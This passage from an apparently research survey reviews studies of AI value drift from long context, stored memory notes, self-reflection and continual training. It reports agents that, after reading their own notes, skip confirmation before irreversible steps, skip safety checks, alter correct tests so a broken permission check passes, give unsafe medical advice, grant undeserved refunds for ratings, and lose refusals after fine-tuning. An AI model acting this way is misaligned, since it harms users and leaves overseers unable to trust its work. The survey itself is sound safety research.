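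Inherited drift also rules out saving time by having a small, fast model write the first few hundred steps and then handing the history to the model under test. If the small model drifts, researchers may attribute its weakness to the larger one.

### Beliefs after argument and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, came closer to testing views that a model acquired in training. They asked models about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, had pairs of models debate each question for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model instead tried to persuade it by supplying information, GPT-5 changed position in 72.7% of cases.

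Reading had a smaller effect. After reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 did its own web research on the same subjects, it changed only 1.7%.

These are raw percentages, so they include answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question twice. GPT-5's 1.7% suggests that such chance reversals are rare on the political questions, but the debates used other questions, chosen partly because models disagree about them. The debates may therefore have caused less than the full 54.7%.

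Geng and colleagues also measured the models' behavior by giving them tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. After the debates, GPT-5's choices had changed in 40.6% of cases. In conversations of two to ten rounds, stated beliefs shifted early and then leveled off, while choices of action kept changing. A laboratory that relied on questionnaires could conclude that an agent had stopped drifting while its behavior was still changing.

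The effect of reading depended on the content of the text as well as its length. With conservative books, beliefs generally shifted further as the excerpt grew from 5,000 to 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive books, a shift usually appeared early or not at all, perhaps because most models already leaned progressive and had less room to move. In a smaller test, the researchers blacked out the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4's rate of change on conservative texts was 90% before this and between 83% and 90% after. The general slant of the text therefore seems to matter too, so counting relevant facts would be a poor way to predict the shift.

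Values can also change without steering. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracked the values that models expressed in each turn of a conversation. In conversations without steering, models expressed their own leaning strongly at first, then more mildly as the simulated user pulled the other way.

Geng and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the debate or reading and did not test how long the changes lasted. If the model's weights are frozen, clearing the context window removes the shift, unless a summary or stored note carries it into the next session.

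### How soon the shift begins

*ContextEcho* measures in the most detail when a change begins, though it measures an assistant's persona, not its values. The researchers cut a recorded coding session at various points, gave a model the text up to each cut, and asked it questions such as which programming language it liked best. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3, with 3 for the reserved manner of a standard assistant. The drift gap is the difference between the model's average score after meaningless filler of the same length and its average after the real session.

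| Agent step | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had shifted at the first step, Sonnet 4.6 shifted between steps 5 and 25, and Opus 4.1 showed no comparable shift in 1,500 steps. Each average is based on 25 answers, with an uncertainty of about ±0.4 points for the three models that shifted, so small changes within a column mean little. In an earlier pilot with five answers per average, Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.60 at the first step, but this result disappeared in the larger sample.

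The researchers later tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions in their collection. The gap was already there at the first measurement and declined slightly afterward. Compaction, which shortens the context, changed the gap by only −0.03 points on average across 169 cases. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had similar effects, which suggests that the model responds to coding work in general more than to a particular chain of events. The size of the effect is less certain, because the average gap was 0.165 points with the main judge but indistinguishable from zero with a combination of two judges. Newer models also differ widely. In runs from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 had almost none.

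This design compresses time more than a fast run does. Since only the text changes, a laboratory can test an agent at step 1,500 by loading the first 1,500 steps instead of running them again. But the model being tested did not write that history. Replay therefore measures how a model responds to a given past, but leaves out the feedback by which an agent's own small slips lead to larger ones.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, the agent-society study from September 2026, measured values more directly and also found that most of the problems occurred at the start. It assigned value profiles from a worldwide survey to 1,238 simulated people, who each held about six conversations of roughly ten turns. Under a strict scoring rule, 1.9% of those running on GPT-4o drifted, 3.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% on Gemma 4 E4B. Under a lenient rule, which doesn't count a move to a balanced position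 as drift, the rates were 0.8%, 1.0% and 2.4%, respectively.

By contrast, more than half of the simulated people failed the strict rule in their first two conversations, before they had built up much history. A test that compared final behavior with the assigned profile would count all of those failures as drift. The low rates apply to borrowed personas over about 60 turns, far shorter than a 90-day deployment. The simulated people also carried written summaries from one conversation to the next, so the study tests stored notes along with context.

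### Does the drift level off?

Whether a long deployment is riskier than a short one depends on whether drift keeps growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level. Their account is easiest to follow with $d_n$ for the amount of drift after $n$ turns:

$$d_{n+1} = \rho\, d_n + b + \text{noise}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of the current drift that carries over to the next turn, and $b$ is what each turn adds. This is a leaky accumulator that drains by a fixed fraction per turn, so at any speed it has the same long-run level:

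$$d^* = \frac{b}{1-\rho}$$

The drift approaches this level if $\rho$ is between −1 and 1. Below −1, the drift swings ever more widely. At $\rho = 1$, each turn adds $b$ forever, and above 1 the growth accelerates.

Dongre and colleagues had models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as three bullet points and an academic tone, while new instructions pushed toward a chattier style. They measured $d_n$ as the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. This is a proxy for keeping to the task, not a measure of values. Their fitted lines imply that almost no drift carried over from one turn to the next, with a $\rho$ of 0.04 for GPT-4.1 itself, −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B.

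Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force that pulls the model back. But a series of independent random numbers would also produce a $\rho$ near zero, because an unusually high number tends to be followed by a lower one. The fits show that divergence fluctuated around a level for eight turns, but not that anything reversed an accumulated drift.

Reminders of the goal lowered the level in simulated customer-service conversations, reducing average divergence by 6% to 12% in three models. The results from the rewriting task were less consistent. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, and the fit for Llama 3.1 8B implies a $\rho$ of −1.44, for which the equation has no stable level.

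Eight or ten turns are too few to show whether drift levels off or keeps growing. Suppose an agent starts with no drift. After 10 turns, it has drifted by $9.6b$ if $\rho$ is 0.99 and by $10b$ if $\rho$ is exactly 1, and no realistic test could distinguish the two. After 3,600 turns, drift has leveled off at $100b$ if $\rho$ is 0.99 but has reached $3{,}600b$ if $\rho$ is 1.

The longer sessions in *ContextEcho* suggest that drift levels off, at least for persona. The fund simulations suggest the opposite, since drift generally increased with the length of the temporary phase. But each extra step in that phase added another example of the competing goal, so $b$ was probably growing too, and the equation assumes that $b$ is constant. That assumption would also fail in a deployment where users push harder every week. Leveling off does not guarantee safety either. A drift score that cannot exceed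 1 has to level off eventually, and an agent that settles at 0.93 has almost completely abandoned its goal.

*Agent Drift* reports the best-known figure for accelerating drift, a median onset of 73 interactions. Its stability index fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions in the first hundred interactions, and by 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Both results come from 847 simulated workflows, not from measurements of working agents. The acceleration follows from the simulation's design, so it is not evidence that $\rho$ exceeds 1 in a real agent.

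## Drift from written memories and self-reflection

Written memory can carry a shift from one session into the next, because the agent acts on its old notes and then writes new ones about what it did. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe this cycle with a single writing rule in place of Hu and colleagues' two operators:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

where $M_t$ is the memory before session $t$, $H_t$ is the dialogue of that session, and $U$ is the rule for writing. The settings $\theta$ include the choice of model that does the writing. In a working deployment $H_t$ also depends on $M_t$, so errors can persist and accumulate. Lam and colleagues contrast this with a fixed reference library, where a bad retrieval spoils a single answer.

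### What repeated summarizing leaves out

A summary has to be shorter than its source, and qualifications are easy to cut. "This customer can have a refund without approval this once, because we shipped the wrong item" may become "this customer can have refunds without approval". The next summary starts from the shorter sentence, so the agent can't recover the qualification unless it kept the original.

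If each rewrite keeps a qualification with probability $r$, the qualification survives $n$ rewrites with probability $r^n$. With $r$ at 0.98, it has a 16% chance of surviving 90 rewrites. Real losses are less regular, since a detail that a model treats as important may survive every time.

Zhu and colleagues measured such losses with the AgingBench benchmark, in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. They tested ten memory systems and six models in six scenarios, such as a research assistant and a company knowledge base. A program planted facts in the dialogues, and at checkpoints the agent answered questions that each had one correct answer.

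The benchmark separates four mechanisms. Compression is the loss of facts when the system writes or rewrites its memory. Interference occurs when similar entries crowd out a fact that is still in the store. Revision failures are answers that give an old value after it has changed. Maintenance losses follow an operational event, which in the main runs is the replacement of the model that maintains the memory. The table shows results at session 50 for five of the systems, all running on GPT-6 Luna.

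| Memory system | Facts lost from memory | Accuracy lost to similar entries | Revised facts answered with an old value | Extra facts lost after a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (keeps the raw history and searches it) | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| MemoryOS (stores extracted items) | 0% | 22% | 85% | 0% |
| Self-managed notes | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Summarize | 56% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |

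The systems that rewrite their memory within a fixed budget lose the most facts, and they lose more as the history grows, but the facts they keep are usually current. Using a better model only sometimes reduces the loss. Self-managed notes lost 76% of facts with GPT-4o mini and 1% with Claude Haiku 5.5, but the consolidating memory lost more with GPT-6 Luna than with GPT-4o mini.

AgingBench measures recall, so none of its questions can show that an agent's priorities have changed. Its dialogues are also scripted, which leaves out the half of the feedback loop where a mistake in one session alters the next. The results are still relevant to values that an agent keeps in writing, because a summarizing memory that drops half of its facts could also drop the line about a manager's approval.

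### Accumulation, events and the clock

Zhu and colleagues call compression and interference "accumulation-driven" because they worsen as the memory grows, and revision and maintenance "event-driven" because a discrete change sets them off. This distinction is independent of the one between step-counted and clock-dependent causes, so event-driven aging need not depend on the clock.

AgingBench changes a fact in a particular session and swaps the model at session 30. Both events would stay at the same place in the sequence whether the sessions ran a minute or a week apart, so this event-driven aging is step-counted. Accumulation can be clock-dependent, as with OpenClaw's nightly consolidation.

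How the event's timing is decided matters. Suppose a vendor retires a model on day 45 of the 90-day deployment. The assistant with 40 interactions a day has completed 1,800 by then, while the one with 80 a day has completed 3,600, so the same event affects assistants with quite different memories. The six-hour laboratory run never reaches day 45, but researchers can swap the model by hand after interaction 1,800 if they know the retirement date in advance.

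### A permission that spreads

Summaries can also change an agent's behavior by making a lesson too broad. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

A fresh session then loaded the note before a simulated task with much higher stakes. A model judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the new tasks at 9. In one set of tasks, the model could look around and find a reason to check with the user before an irreversible step. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking in less than 1% of cases. With its own note, it went ahead without asking in about 80%, both in coding and in everyday matters such as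 housing and finance. Opus 4.7's rate rose from under 1% to 58% in everyday matters, and Fable 5's from 1% to 5%.

The researchers distinguish between overgeneralizing the lesson when writing the memory and overgeneralizing it when reading the memory. Let $sc(H)$ be the situations in which the original exchange justifies the behavior, and $sc(m)$ the situations the stored memory covers. If $sc(m)$ extends beyond $sc(H)$, the agent overgeneralized when writing. If the agent also applies the behavior outside $sc(m)$, it overgeneralized when reading.

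A word-for-word transcript has the same scope as the history, so any harm it causes comes from reading it. On everyday tasks, transcripts raised Sonnet 4.6's unsafe rate to 34%, compared with 79% for notes. Writing notes therefore seems to add a good deal of harm, although notes are also shorter and more prominent than transcripts. One of Sonnet 4.6's notes began, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

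Better note-taking may not be enough to prevent unsafe actions. Judges rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, but even the narrower notes led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6's unsafe actions also increased, even though it wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes.

An agent that skips confirmation may only be doing what it thinks the user wants, but two details suggest a change in priorities. In the high-stakes session, the agent had instructions to be careful with irreversible actions, so it had not simply lost the rule. And in a second set of tasks, Sonnet 4.6 skipped a safety check in 66% of coding cases, even though it could run the check without bothering anyone and the user had asked only for fewer questions.

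Other notes pushed the same models in opposite directions. After a user in distress asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred that user's weaker poem over a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After a user complained about feedback that had let errors through, Opus 4.7 found nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%.

### How many sessions it takes

Liang and colleagues also varied how many sessions each note was based on. In each session, the agent correctly repaired an outdated software test. It then encountered a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The table shows how often the agent altered this test so that it no longer caught the defect.

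| Model | No memory | 1 session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

Each figure with memory comes from 600 trials but only six notes, so one unusual note can change it a lot. That may be why Opus 4.8's figure peaks at ten sessions. Fable 5's figures are somewhat too low because a safety filter ended many of its sessions and the researchers counted those as harmless.

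For most of these models, most of the change came within five sessions. A laboratory hardly needs compression to find this drift, as long as it tests the agent on tasks unlike those that produced the notes. An agent tested only on more outdated tests would appear to work perfectly.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that memories of a user's private habits can affect how an agent does professional tasks. They built 105 scenarios, each with five or six memories about the user. In one, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose between quick and thorough validation before merging a large product catalog. Across eight models, 38% to 83% of the critical settings changed for the worse with such memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

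Those rates describe worst cases, because an automated process revised each scenario over four attempts to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2. When the researchers paired scenarios with memories written for other scenarios, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4. Three widely used memory programs often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference, so "skims novels" became something like a general instruction to be quick. The study measured tool settings in single calls, so it shows how a stored preference can affect a call but not whether the effect grows.

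In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that telling four models a user's age, occupation or disability measurably changed the values the models cited in their reasoning, even though the information had no bearing on the questions that followed. They did not test whether the models' actions changed.

### Notes to a successor

A model that reads an old note usually cannot see the session in which it was written. Without that context, it cannot tell a considered judgment from a passing mood, so it treats whatever the note describes as a premise.

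Hall and Nguyen (2026) tested this with political attitudes in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had it summarize a technical document. For half the agents, the manager soon accepted the work with clear feedback. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The experiment also varied pay, the manager's tone and the threat of replacement. It ran for 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

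In a survey afterward, the overworked agents expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy, by 2% to 5% of the seven-point scale. Sonnet 4.5's answers varied so little that its shift was 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Pay and the manager's manners made no large difference.

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the agents wrote a brief note for a future instance working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. New agents then read the notes and did only the light version of the job. On average, those with notes from overworked predecessors still leaned the same way. A filter for political opinions in memory files would have caught very few of these notes.

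Hall and Nguyen measured stated attitudes and did not check whether the agents' work changed. They also saw signs that some models had detected that they were in a study. A model that reads about pointless rejections may be completing a familiar story about exploited workers, in which case the effect could disappear in settings that resemble that story less.

The follow-up covered only one handover, so it doesn't establish the long-run effect. If each successor passed on half of the shift it inherited, almost nothing would remain after ten handovers, but the shift would grow if each one embellished the story.

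### Rewarded habits

Shao and colleagues studied memories that record what worked. In their first test, a coding agent worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. They compared this with an empty memory, so part of the effect may come from having a lot of extra coding text in the context rather than from the strategies themselves.

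The second test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote a history of past actions and ratings for each case, then posed a new query. In one medical case, the history favored reassurance, and the agent advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8%, compared with zero for the same models without memory. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the rate to 51.4%.

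Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test on 11 newer models. In customer service, ten of them gave unsafe responses in 90% or 100% of cases with memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any of the four fields. The sales cases are weaker evidence of memory's effect, because the other ten models already failed 40% to 80% of them without memory.

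Hand-written histories cannot show how a habit forms, so Shao and colleagues also let a service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated interactions, testing it with ten queries every ten rounds. The agent behaved safely until round 60, after which its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then linked refunds with high ratings.

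This was a single run with a coarse measure, and inferring the cause from a log is weaker evidence than rerunning the rounds without the refund. Still, it shows that step-counted drift can be sudden. If such an incident has a 1 in 55 chance of occurring in any round, about 16% of identical 100-round runs would never contain one, so a laboratory that ran the test once could wrongly conclude that the agent was stable.

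### When the loop damps or amplifies a shift

Whether a small bias grows depends largely on which experiences the agent saves to memory. Suppose an assistant starts with 20 stored cases, one of which ended in an undeserved refund. For each new request, it retrieves one case at random and repeats the action recorded in it. If it saves all outcomes equally often, refunds will make up 5% of its memory on average, although the share in any single run can differ widely from 5% by chance.

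If customers reward refunds with better ratings, so that the agent saves 90% of refund cases and 60% of the others, refunds typically make up about a quarter of the memory after 3,600 interactions. In four runs out of five, their final share is between roughly 5% and 50%, depending mostly on luck in the early rounds. If a supervisor instead criticizes undeserved refunds and the agent saves only 30% of them, their share falls to about 0.5%.

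The agent uses its memory the same way in all three versions. The loop amplifies a habit when the habit produces the evidence that supports it, and damps the habit when someone who does not rely on the agent's memory regularly corrects it. If the habit is damped by a fixed fraction per step, it settles at a stable level, as in the recurrence for a growing context.

In a live experiment by Liu and colleagues, outside material made an agent more cautious. The researchers let OpenClaw agents read and post for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could edit their SOUL files, which hold their core behavioral instructions. The researchers then gave four models a SOUL file that one agent had rewritten and tested them against 30 attacks that used instructions hidden in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest model, from 7 to 4 for another, and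 by one each for the remaining two.

The likely reason is that Moltbook had many warnings at the time, with 34 of its 100 most popular posts about safety awareness. The agents might have learned something else over another two days. The test measured resistance to attacks, not values in general, and its result comes from one rewritten file. Agents that started with strict safety instructions mostly left their files unchanged, which suggests that the initial text can limit later changes.

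### Self-reflection without outside evidence

Some agents revise their notes or instructions by thinking them over, with no customer or supervisor involved. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation). Each model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it and left a message for its successor or declared that no further change was needed. It did this nine times, three when told to become better, three when told to become happier, and three when told to do whatever it liked.

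The choice of model affected behavior more than the instructions did. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, Opus usually after one to three versions. GPT-4o did so in one of its nine runs, and in a run that Stroganov extended, it was still adding material at version 101. Gemini 3 Pro built elaborate personas that swung back and forth.

The stated values were much steadier than the prompts around them, which drifted without settling in one model and cycled in another. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models and persisted even through the run of 101 versions, although the wording kept changing.

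This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Stroganov analyzed what the prompts said and did not measure how the models behaved under them. The Claude runs are also little evidence of long-term stability, since a model that stops after two versions has had no chance to drift. The best evidence for stability is one very long run on an old model.

Other closed loops also tend to settle. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) found that models repeatedly evaluating their own reasoning increasingly rephrased their earlier conclusions. One step of outside checking brought new progress, but only for a while. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that each model's two-speaker dialogues ended in a characteristic region, even from different random starts. Four models moved into spiritual or symbolic language within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Both studies measured the content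 and style of the text, and neither shows that a model's priorities changed.

A loop that settles in isolation may not settle in deployment, where customers can reward one kind of answer. None of these models had such customers, and in the refund example their reward makes the habit grow.

### What triggers the writing

These loops are step-counted when a countable event triggers each write and the inputs do not depend on the clock. Writing a note after every completed task meets the first requirement, as does summarizing whenever the context reaches a token limit. If the limit is 200,000 tokens and each interaction takes 2,000, the software summarizes once every 100 interactions, or 36 times in 3,600 interactions, regardless of how fast the agent runs.

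If the laboratory shortens tool outputs so that an interaction takes 1,000 tokens, the same run contains 18 summaries. If a qualification has a 98% chance of surviving each summary, it would last to the end of 70% of laboratory runs but only 48% of deployments.

"After every session" is a less reliable trigger, because software may decide by the clock when a session is over. If a session closes after an hour of silence and the agent then writes a note, a 90-day deployment with quiet nights produces at least 90 notes, and the agent treats each one as a premise in later sessions. The six-hour run, at one message every 6 seconds, is a single session, so the agent doesn't write its first note until the test is over. Timed consolidation and memories that fade by the hour cause similar mismatches.

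The laboratory can reproduce session boundaries simply by ending each session after the same interaction as in the deployment's records, regardless of the time, and having the agent write its note at that point.

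## Drift from weight updates

An agent that learns continually stores its experience in its weights as well as in its notes. It does this through gradient steps. In each step, a training program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes a loss (a number for how far the outputs are from the desired ones), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, g(w_k, B_k)$$

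$w_k$ stands for all the weights after $k$ steps, $B_k$ is the batch, $g$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. The equation has no time variable, so neither the duration of a step nor the wait before the next one affects the new weights. Most training programs also keep a running average of past gradients, in which older gradients fade by a fixed fraction per step, however long the step takes.

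The order of the batches matters because each step starts where the last one ended. In a simple case, a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves half the distance to a target at each step. Example A has a target of 1, and example B has a target of −1. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Training on B and then A moves it to −0.5 and then to +0.25, so in both cases the weight ends closer to the target of the last example.

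### Self-training without users

Shao and colleagues tested models that produce their own training data. In the Absolute-Zero method, one model alternates between writing coding tasks and solving them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. This training involves no customer or calendar, so both the update condition and the input condition hold. The table shows how safely four models responded to harmful requests before and after training. HarmBench contains 400 such requests, SALAD-Bench over 21,000, and RedCode-Gen 160 requests for malicious code.

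| Model | Safe on HarmBench | Safe on SALAD-Bench | Refusals on RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| 7B coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Safety declined even when the self-generated tasks contained nothing openly harmful. The tests measured only refusal and safe output, so they don't show why the models changed. A model rewarded for solving many coding tasks may treat a request for malware as just another task, which would explain why safety fell most on RedCode-Gen.

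Shao and colleagues trained the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The published curves show safety falling gradually throughout, and they call the decline cumulative, in contrast to the sudden collapse in their memory experiment. But the curves are smoothed, which makes a sudden drop look gradual, so it is more certain that safety fell than that it fell gradually.

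Part of any such change could be measurement noise. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 math problems, with the software always picking the most probable token. The verdict still changed on 7.5% of the problems, mainly because the server grouped the requests differently. If HarmBench verdicts flipped as often, and in random directions, the safe rate of an unchanged model would typically move by about 1.4 points. The drops in the table are several times larger.

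The same calculation weakens another finding. Shao and colleagues gave the 7B base model extra safety training afterward, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, and concluded that this did not fully restore the original 64%. But the remaining gap is only five requests, which is well within the noise.

They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a desktop computer through exercises of increasing difficulty. Across 140 risky cases, it completed the unsafe action 39.5% of the time before training and 55.3% afterward. For example, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers before training, but did so afterward. The researchers tested SEAgent only before and after training, so their results don't show how quickly its behavior changed.

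Xu and colleagues found no clear loss of refusals in a self-training run of similar length, about 270 gradient steps. A first test with 10 prompts showed a 10-point fall, but it disappeared with 50 prompts. Their data can only rule out changes larger than about 11 points, so the result is compatible with the HarmBench declines that Shao and colleagues report.

### Gradual decline or sudden change

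Values can shift very early in training. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at intervals during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became more supportive of immigration instead.

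Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed the models' stances less, though there were exceptions, such as a rise of 0.27 in supportive answers on climate change with one method. The early jump may overstate how much a deployed agent's stances would change. Bhatia and colleagues started from raw pretrained models, so part of the change was probably the model learning to answer like an assistant, which a deployed agent already does.

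Other studies start from finished assistants and train them on bad examples. Researchers reported in early 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it express hostile views on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, followed this effect during training. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code over 43 steps and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned in each of two runs.

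In one DeepSeek run, the difference between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. Then its alignment deteriorated sharply. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. These onsets depend partly on the statistics, since the test can't detect a slow decline until it is large enough. Still, a laboratory that extrapolated from only the first few updates would have judged both models safe.

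In the same experiments, scores on TruthfulQA, an honesty test that measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell significantly in 13 runs, compared with 7 for the broader alignment test. TruthfulQA scores also tracked the learning of the task more closely. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code as training data, misalignment appeared after the models had learned about 39% of the task on average. A developer therefore can't assume that a number of training steps that is safe for one kind of data is safe for another.

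The learning rate also changes how much drift a given amount of training produces. Schreiber and Goldstein reduced GPT-4o's learning rate to 0.03 times the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. How much the model has learned from the data may predict misalignment better than the number of steps does. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. None of the learning rate schedules they tried gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. If the loss drops steeply within a few steps, misalignment that rises smoothly with learning can look sudden when plotted against steps.

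Some sudden changes come from the format of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after just 40 safe examples and to stay aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of matched length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. A laboratory that trained on shortened versions of real conversations could introduce a similar artifact.

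*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven alignment-related directions in the internal activity of four models. Its monitors separated dangerous from harmless training with error rates of about 2% over 468 checkpoints. However, harmless training could also move the internal activity a long way, so the size of a movement alone is poor evidence of value drift.

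### What triggers an update

Clock time can affect weight updates through the software that decides when to train. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updates its weights only when it has collected enough data and its user appears to be away. The agent treats the user as away during their sleeping hours, during a meeting in their calendar, or after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity. If the user returns, training pauses and resumes later. The tests measured accuracy on office-style computer tasks and did not examine values. With the full system, one model's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 40.6%.

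A six-hour daytime run would not resemble 90 nights of sleep, and the number of weight updates would depend on how the laboratory delivers the messages. If a program imitates keystrokes every 6 seconds, the computer never seems idle, so the weights never change unless there is a meeting in the calendar. If the program sends the messages over a network, nobody touches the keyboard, so after half an hour the agent treats the user as absent and can train for the rest of the test.

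A trigger that counts interactions avoids this problem. In the 90-day deployment with 40 interactions a day, an update after every 100 interactions gives 36 updates. The six-hour run contains the same 3,600 interactions, so it also gives 36 updates, one every ten minutes. Each update may consist of several gradient steps, but both runs have the same number of steps if the software uses the same batch size and number of passes over the data.

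With a weekly update, the deployment completes 12 updates over 90 days, each on 280 interactions. The last 240 interactions have not yet affected the weights when the period ends. The six-hour run includes no weekly update unless the laboratory simulates the timer, as *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) does for agents' scheduled jobs. A tester who starts the update by hand at the end gets one update on all 3,600 interactions. This is a poor substitute for 12 updates because the original model, rather than a series of updated ones, handled every interaction.

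The laboratory could instead start an update after every 280 interactions, but this would match the deployment only while traffic is steady. If the assistant handles 70 interactions in a holiday week and 490 the week after, the deployment trains once on 70 and once on 490, whereas the laboratory trains twice on 280. When the software uses the same number of gradient steps for every weekly job, the 70 holiday interactions get as much training as the 490 later ones, so each holiday interaction has seven times the influence of a later one. The laboratory's equal batches would not reproduce that imbalance.

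### Which model produced the data

A gradient step also doesn't depend on how many days old its data is. An example recorded in March has the same effect in June if the weights are the same, although its content may be out of date. When an agent learns from its own conduct, the relevant age is the number of updates between the model that produced the data and the model now training on it. MetaClaw uses version numbers to track a related problem. When the agent's written skills change, it discards training samples from before the change, however recent they are.

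Suppose that CodeBot's users object to its refusals, and each update lowers its refusal rate on borderline requests in proportion to the number of refusals in the batch. If the current model produces each batch, each update might remove 2% of the current rate, leaving 48% of the original rate after 36 updates. Now suppose the laboratory saves time by having the original model produce all 3,600 interactions before training on them in 36 batches. Every batch contains as many refusals as the first, so each update removes 2% of the original rate. Only 28% is left after the same number of updates, so the laboratory overestimates the drift.

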